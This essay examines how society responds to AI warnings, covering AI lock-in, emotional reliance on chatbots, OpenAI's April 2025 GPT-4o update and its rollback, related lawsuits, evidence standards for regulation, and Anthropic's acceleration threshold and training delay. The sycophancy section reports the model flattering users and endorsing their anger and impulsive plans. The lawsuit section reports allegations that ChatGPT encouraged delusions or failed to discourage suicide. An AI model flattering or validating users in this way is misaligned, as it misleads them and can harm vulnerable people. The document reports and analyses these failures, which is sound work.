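A company that finds a danger in an unreleased model can hold the model back before any customer relies on it. But most warnings about AI concern products that people already use, or AI as a whole. The options for responding to those warnings depend on how locked in the technology has become.

### How locked in AI is

The usual signs of lock-in are a dominant market share, lost substitutes, sunk capital and dependent users. In late 2026, the last two are easy to see in AI. More than a billion people use it. By Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, though the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI (The Next Web, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, 2026). Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky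 warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure faster than anyone is guarding against the risks.

The other two signs are weaker. Several companies sell models of similar quality, so a customer who dislikes one can usually find another. People did most of their current work without AI a few years ago, so the older methods still exist, at least until the people who know them retire.

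How hard it is to change course depends on what needs changing.

| What needs changing | Difficulty in late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model on its developer's own servers | Low | The developer can restore an older version within days |
| A model that people have downloaded | Very high | Nobody can recall the copies |
| A company's main product | High | Customers, investors and contracts for computing power depend on it |
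| AI as a whole | Very high | Too many users, companies and governments would have to agree |

Businesses can also become tied to a particular model. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using downloadable Chinese models. The report's Republican sponsors warn that removing the models would take years. The sponsors want to restrict them, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but a company that has adapted a model to its own data and software would certainly need time to replace it.

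Developers' own contracts constrain them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has $895.4 billion of commitments for computing power and took in $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic presumably expects its revenue to grow enough to cover them, which means it has to keep selling better models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI.

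A warning that called for abandoning AI altogether would therefore need overwhelming evidence, but few warnings go that far. A developer can still change how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager without affecting programmers who use the same model, just as manufacturers could remove CFCs from spray cans long before they could remove them from refrigerators.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Emotional reliance is one harm that AI companies have already warned about and then acted on. It occurs when someone depends on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that damages their health or their relationships with people.

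Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was alarmed at how readily people confided in it. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues gave a more specific warning in 2022 in *Too human and not human enough*, which analysed forum posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users felt that Replika had needs they had to look after, and some described harm to their mental health. Forum posts can't show how common these experiences were, but they were a reason to look for them among users of other chatbots.

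OpenAI looked to a limited extent at whether people might become attached to GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card*, published that August, reported that some people in early testing had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that these cases appeared harmless but called for study over longer periods. It also predicted that people might feel less need for human company, which could help lonely people but might harm healthy relationships. This was a specific warning about its own product, although one sentence from a tester is little evidence of harm.

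*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, followed within months. It describes a four-week experiment with 981 people, whom the researchers randomly assigned to use text or one of two voices and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how long to spend on it, so the experiment could not show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more. Researchers studying teenagers and social media have had the same difficulty telling cause from effect.

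### The update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users excessively, which researchers call sycophancy. It endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans as well as their good ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought these ratings had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

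Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the test results and user feedback, and later called this the wrong decision. After two days of complaints it changed the model's instructions, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

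A company that stopped every launch over unease as vague as the testers' would release very little, but OpenAI had better reasons to worry. It had named emotional reliance as a risk eight months earlier. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had also shown, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Anyone who knew of that result could have predicted that user ratings would reward flattery, and that a trial measuring whether people liked the update would not catch it. In the terms used for older technologies, this fault was discoverable with little effort, and other researchers already knew its cause.

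### The lawsuits

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide that April sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence and cut short its safety testing. OpenAI denies responsibility. It argued in court that the boy had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which dependent users are likely to have.

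Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, and that the company also faces more than a dozen private suits. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Some complaints also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

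Individual tragedies are poor evidence of ChatGPT's average effect because so many people use it. In October 2025 it had about 800 million weekly users. At the world's average suicide rate, roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots made no difference. Some would have discussed suicide with ChatGPT beforehand. Conversation records may show that the chatbot behaved badly in one case, but only a comparison between groups could show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of deaths.

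That month, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which comes to about 1.2 million people. It cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. OpenAI had also begun to include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for new models, 14 months after its own warning.

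| Date | Estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First specific warning | 2022 for companion chatbots, August 2024 for ChatGPT | The Replika study and OpenAI's system card |
| Persuasive evidence | 2025 that some users become attached; still lacking on how many it harms | The four-week experiment and OpenAI's own estimates |
| Lock-in | Roughly 2023 to 2025 for the product; low for any one model | Weekly users rose from about 200 million in August 2024 to 800 million in October 2025 |
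| Effective action | April 2025 for the flattering update; unproven for reliance in general | OpenAI restored the old version; later measures await independent study |

The claim that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early fits this case badly. Somebody had described the harm before three-quarters of ChatGPT's later users had started using it, and OpenAI could have added a test for flattery with very little effort. Such a test would have been a proportionate response to a weak warning. A ban would have been disproportionate, because in 2024 nobody had shown that ChatGPT hurt anyone, and it may have helped some lonely people.

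Users' reliance on a model can also make it hard to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested as if they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. It finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The switch was technically easy, but the users who most wanted to keep the model may also have been those most at risk from it.

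Legislators acted more slowly than the company, but without the decades of delay seen with lead and asbestos. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) cites a California law, SB 243, that requires companion chatbots to have disclosures and safety procedures for conversations with minors. The law took effect in January 2026.

### How much evidence should be enough

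In August 2024 OpenAI and its regulators faced a small version of the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Strict rules on how chatbots talk to users might have achieved nothing, but waiting for proof of harm meant hundreds of millions more people would be using ChatGPT by the time the proof arrived.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell object to waiting for strong proof before regulating AI. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because harms that are easy to measure or have happened before are easier to study, and because companies choose what to disclose about their own products. A regulator who demands a high standard of proof for everything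 will therefore neglect some kinds of harm more than others.

The point about bias seems stronger than the one about history. Tobacco companies asked for more research in bad faith, but others may ask for it in good faith, and some warnings are false. But if most of the missing evidence is the kind companies would rather not produce, a regulator can't treat its absence as reassuring.

Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, rather than simply ban things sooner. Such rules could require developers to register and document their models, assess the risks and protect whistleblowers. The researchers list 15 goals of this kind and find that all seven governments they examined, including those of China, the European Union and the United States, could do more to meet them.

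Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue for basing policy on evidence in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), an article in *Science*, but many of their proposals are similar to the other group's. They would encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. The two groups disagree more about what to do while evidence is thin than about whether to collect it. A duty to report what testers notice imposes little burden, so even a sceptic about chatbot reliance could have supported one in 2024.

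Eguiluz and colleagues describe another way to produce evidence, the "regulatory sandboxes" in EU law, where developers try out a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The authority can suspend the trial if serious risks to health, safety or rights appear. This should work well for harms that show up during a trial, but it would probably miss a dependence that takes two years to develop.

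Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on getting decisions about each model right. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to be able to cope with the harm that some of them will do. They describe such resilience as the most neglected defence. They accept that slowing change can give society valuable time, but object to treating slower progress in AI as the main way to keep people safe.

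In the chatbot case, resilience might mean doctors who ask patients about chatbot use and crisis services that know how to respond. These measures would help whichever company's product was involved, without anyone having to prove in court that GPT-4o was worse than its rivals. The proposal partly resembles Wildavsky's, though he trusted mainly in growing wealth, while Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions. It also has a similar weakness, because even adaptable people can't recover from a sufficiently sudden disaster, and they still need some idea of what is coming to decide which services to strengthen.

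Kapoor and colleagues also want early warnings, particularly of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models do the research that produces better AI models. They think most tests of this use problems with easily checked answers, the kind on which models have improved fastest. In their first tests, they asked AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. The result is good evidence that those agents could not replace a researcher, but AI could speed up research a great deal without writing an acceptable paper by itself.

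### Responses fixed in advance

A developer or government can avoid some of this dispute by announcing in advance what it will do if a test gives a certain result. People can then argue about the standard of proof before they know whose product will fail the test, and the developer has less room to explain away a bad result. OpenAI made a modest commitment of this kind in May 2025, when it promised to block launches over worrying behaviour even if users seemed to like the new version.

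Those who make such promises can later change them, and a company can change its own policy more easily than lawmakers can change a law. The EU's AI Act set dates well in advance for its duties on high-risk systems, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

Timing is a harder problem because it takes time to confirm that progress has sped up. Suppose AI doubles the pace of progress in January, but the developer needs six months of results to be sure. By July it has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace, and the safeguards meant for the faster pace are only starting. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research allows for this delay. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have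 a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" two years of ordinary progress in one year, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

Anthropic changed its account of this twice in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October 2026 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, partly on the basis of expectations. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research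 is heading.

Acting on a forecast gives a company more time but makes a false alarm more likely, so the company should choose a response it would not greatly regret if the forecast proved wrong. The steps Anthropic had planned mostly fit that description. They include recording important development work, using AI to look for threats from staff and models, and testing safeguards more rigorously. Its policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

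### The six-week delay

Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the announcement on 30 November. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had recently decided to require better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model. He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

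Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, thought this delay would change the timetable very little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives their estimates for the delay and for "waiting periods", during which a company must not use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period, and Amodei has proposed one of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

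| Measure | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

Six weeks of waiting causes only two or three days of delay because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the run can use better methods than it would have had in November. A waiting period causes a longer delay because the company has to do without each new model's help during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results, with a 60-day wait delaying superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delaying it by 37. But they used the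 AI Futures Project's own model, so their results don't independently test its assumptions. Lifland thinks two to three days is slightly too low and warns that the estimates for waiting periods are very uncertain.

The estimate also doesn't capture everything the delay achieved. Amodei wanted time to secure and align one model, and six weeks of work on its security could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on nearly the same date. But Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had called in September for slower progress so that work on risks could keep up, and the delay did almost nothing toward that goal.

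Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. A few well-used months could be enough if Amodei is right, but even a 90-day waiting period would be far too short if Lifland is.

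Competition limits what any company will do alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They said each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed Amodei's September appeal but policymakers' reactions were mixed.

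Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, doubts that warnings alone will move governments to act. He argues that major changes in international institutions usually follow a crisis, as the United Nations followed the Second World War. He treats the Montreal Protocol as a case where governments acted swiftly, but when they signed it they had satellite pictures of a hole in the ozone layer, and manufacturers could sell substitutes for the chemicals that caused it. There is no comparable measurement of AI's risks that everyone accepts, and no substitute provides the advantage of developing AI first.

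### Checking a private warning

Outsiders could not easily check Anthropic's statement of 10 November. Zinner points out that the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Anthropic also removed evidence from METR's published assessment, including the company's own forecasts for future models.

Even with full access, honest evaluators could have disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. No one can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

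Anthropic had reasons both to declare the threshold met and not to, so its incentives do not show whether the declaration was accurate either. A company about to sell shares might like investors to believe that its AI is speeding up its research, and critics have long accused Anthropic of hype. But the declaration also invited calls for costly precautions. DuPont's private findings about PFAS were easier to interpret because the company had nothing to gain by inventing evidence against its own product.

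The training delay raised the same doubt. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one person asked whether Anthropic might have reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That offers some protection, but it is unreliable, since employees at DuPont and Philip Morris mostly kept quiet for years. An outsider with access to records of how Anthropic used its computers could check far more reliably.

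Amodei wants the law to require every leading AI company to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. He also wants government agencies or licensed organisations to test models, and the government to have the power to block dangerous training or releases. Lifland supports all of this, though he expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of assessing risk is so immature.

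Evaluators need both access and permission to tell someone who can act on what they find. Chesterman notes that a few private companies decide what advanced AI to build, how quickly, and when to release it. If evaluators can report only to those companies, nobody able to overrule the companies will learn of the dangers they find. Medicines regulators have for decades handled a similar problem by reading companies' confidential trial data without publishing all of it. An AI regulator could do the same with forecasts that Anthropic considers too useful to its rivals to publish. It could also ask for softer evidence, such as the doubts OpenAI's testers had about an update in April 2025. The public learned of those doubts only after the company had withdrawn the update.
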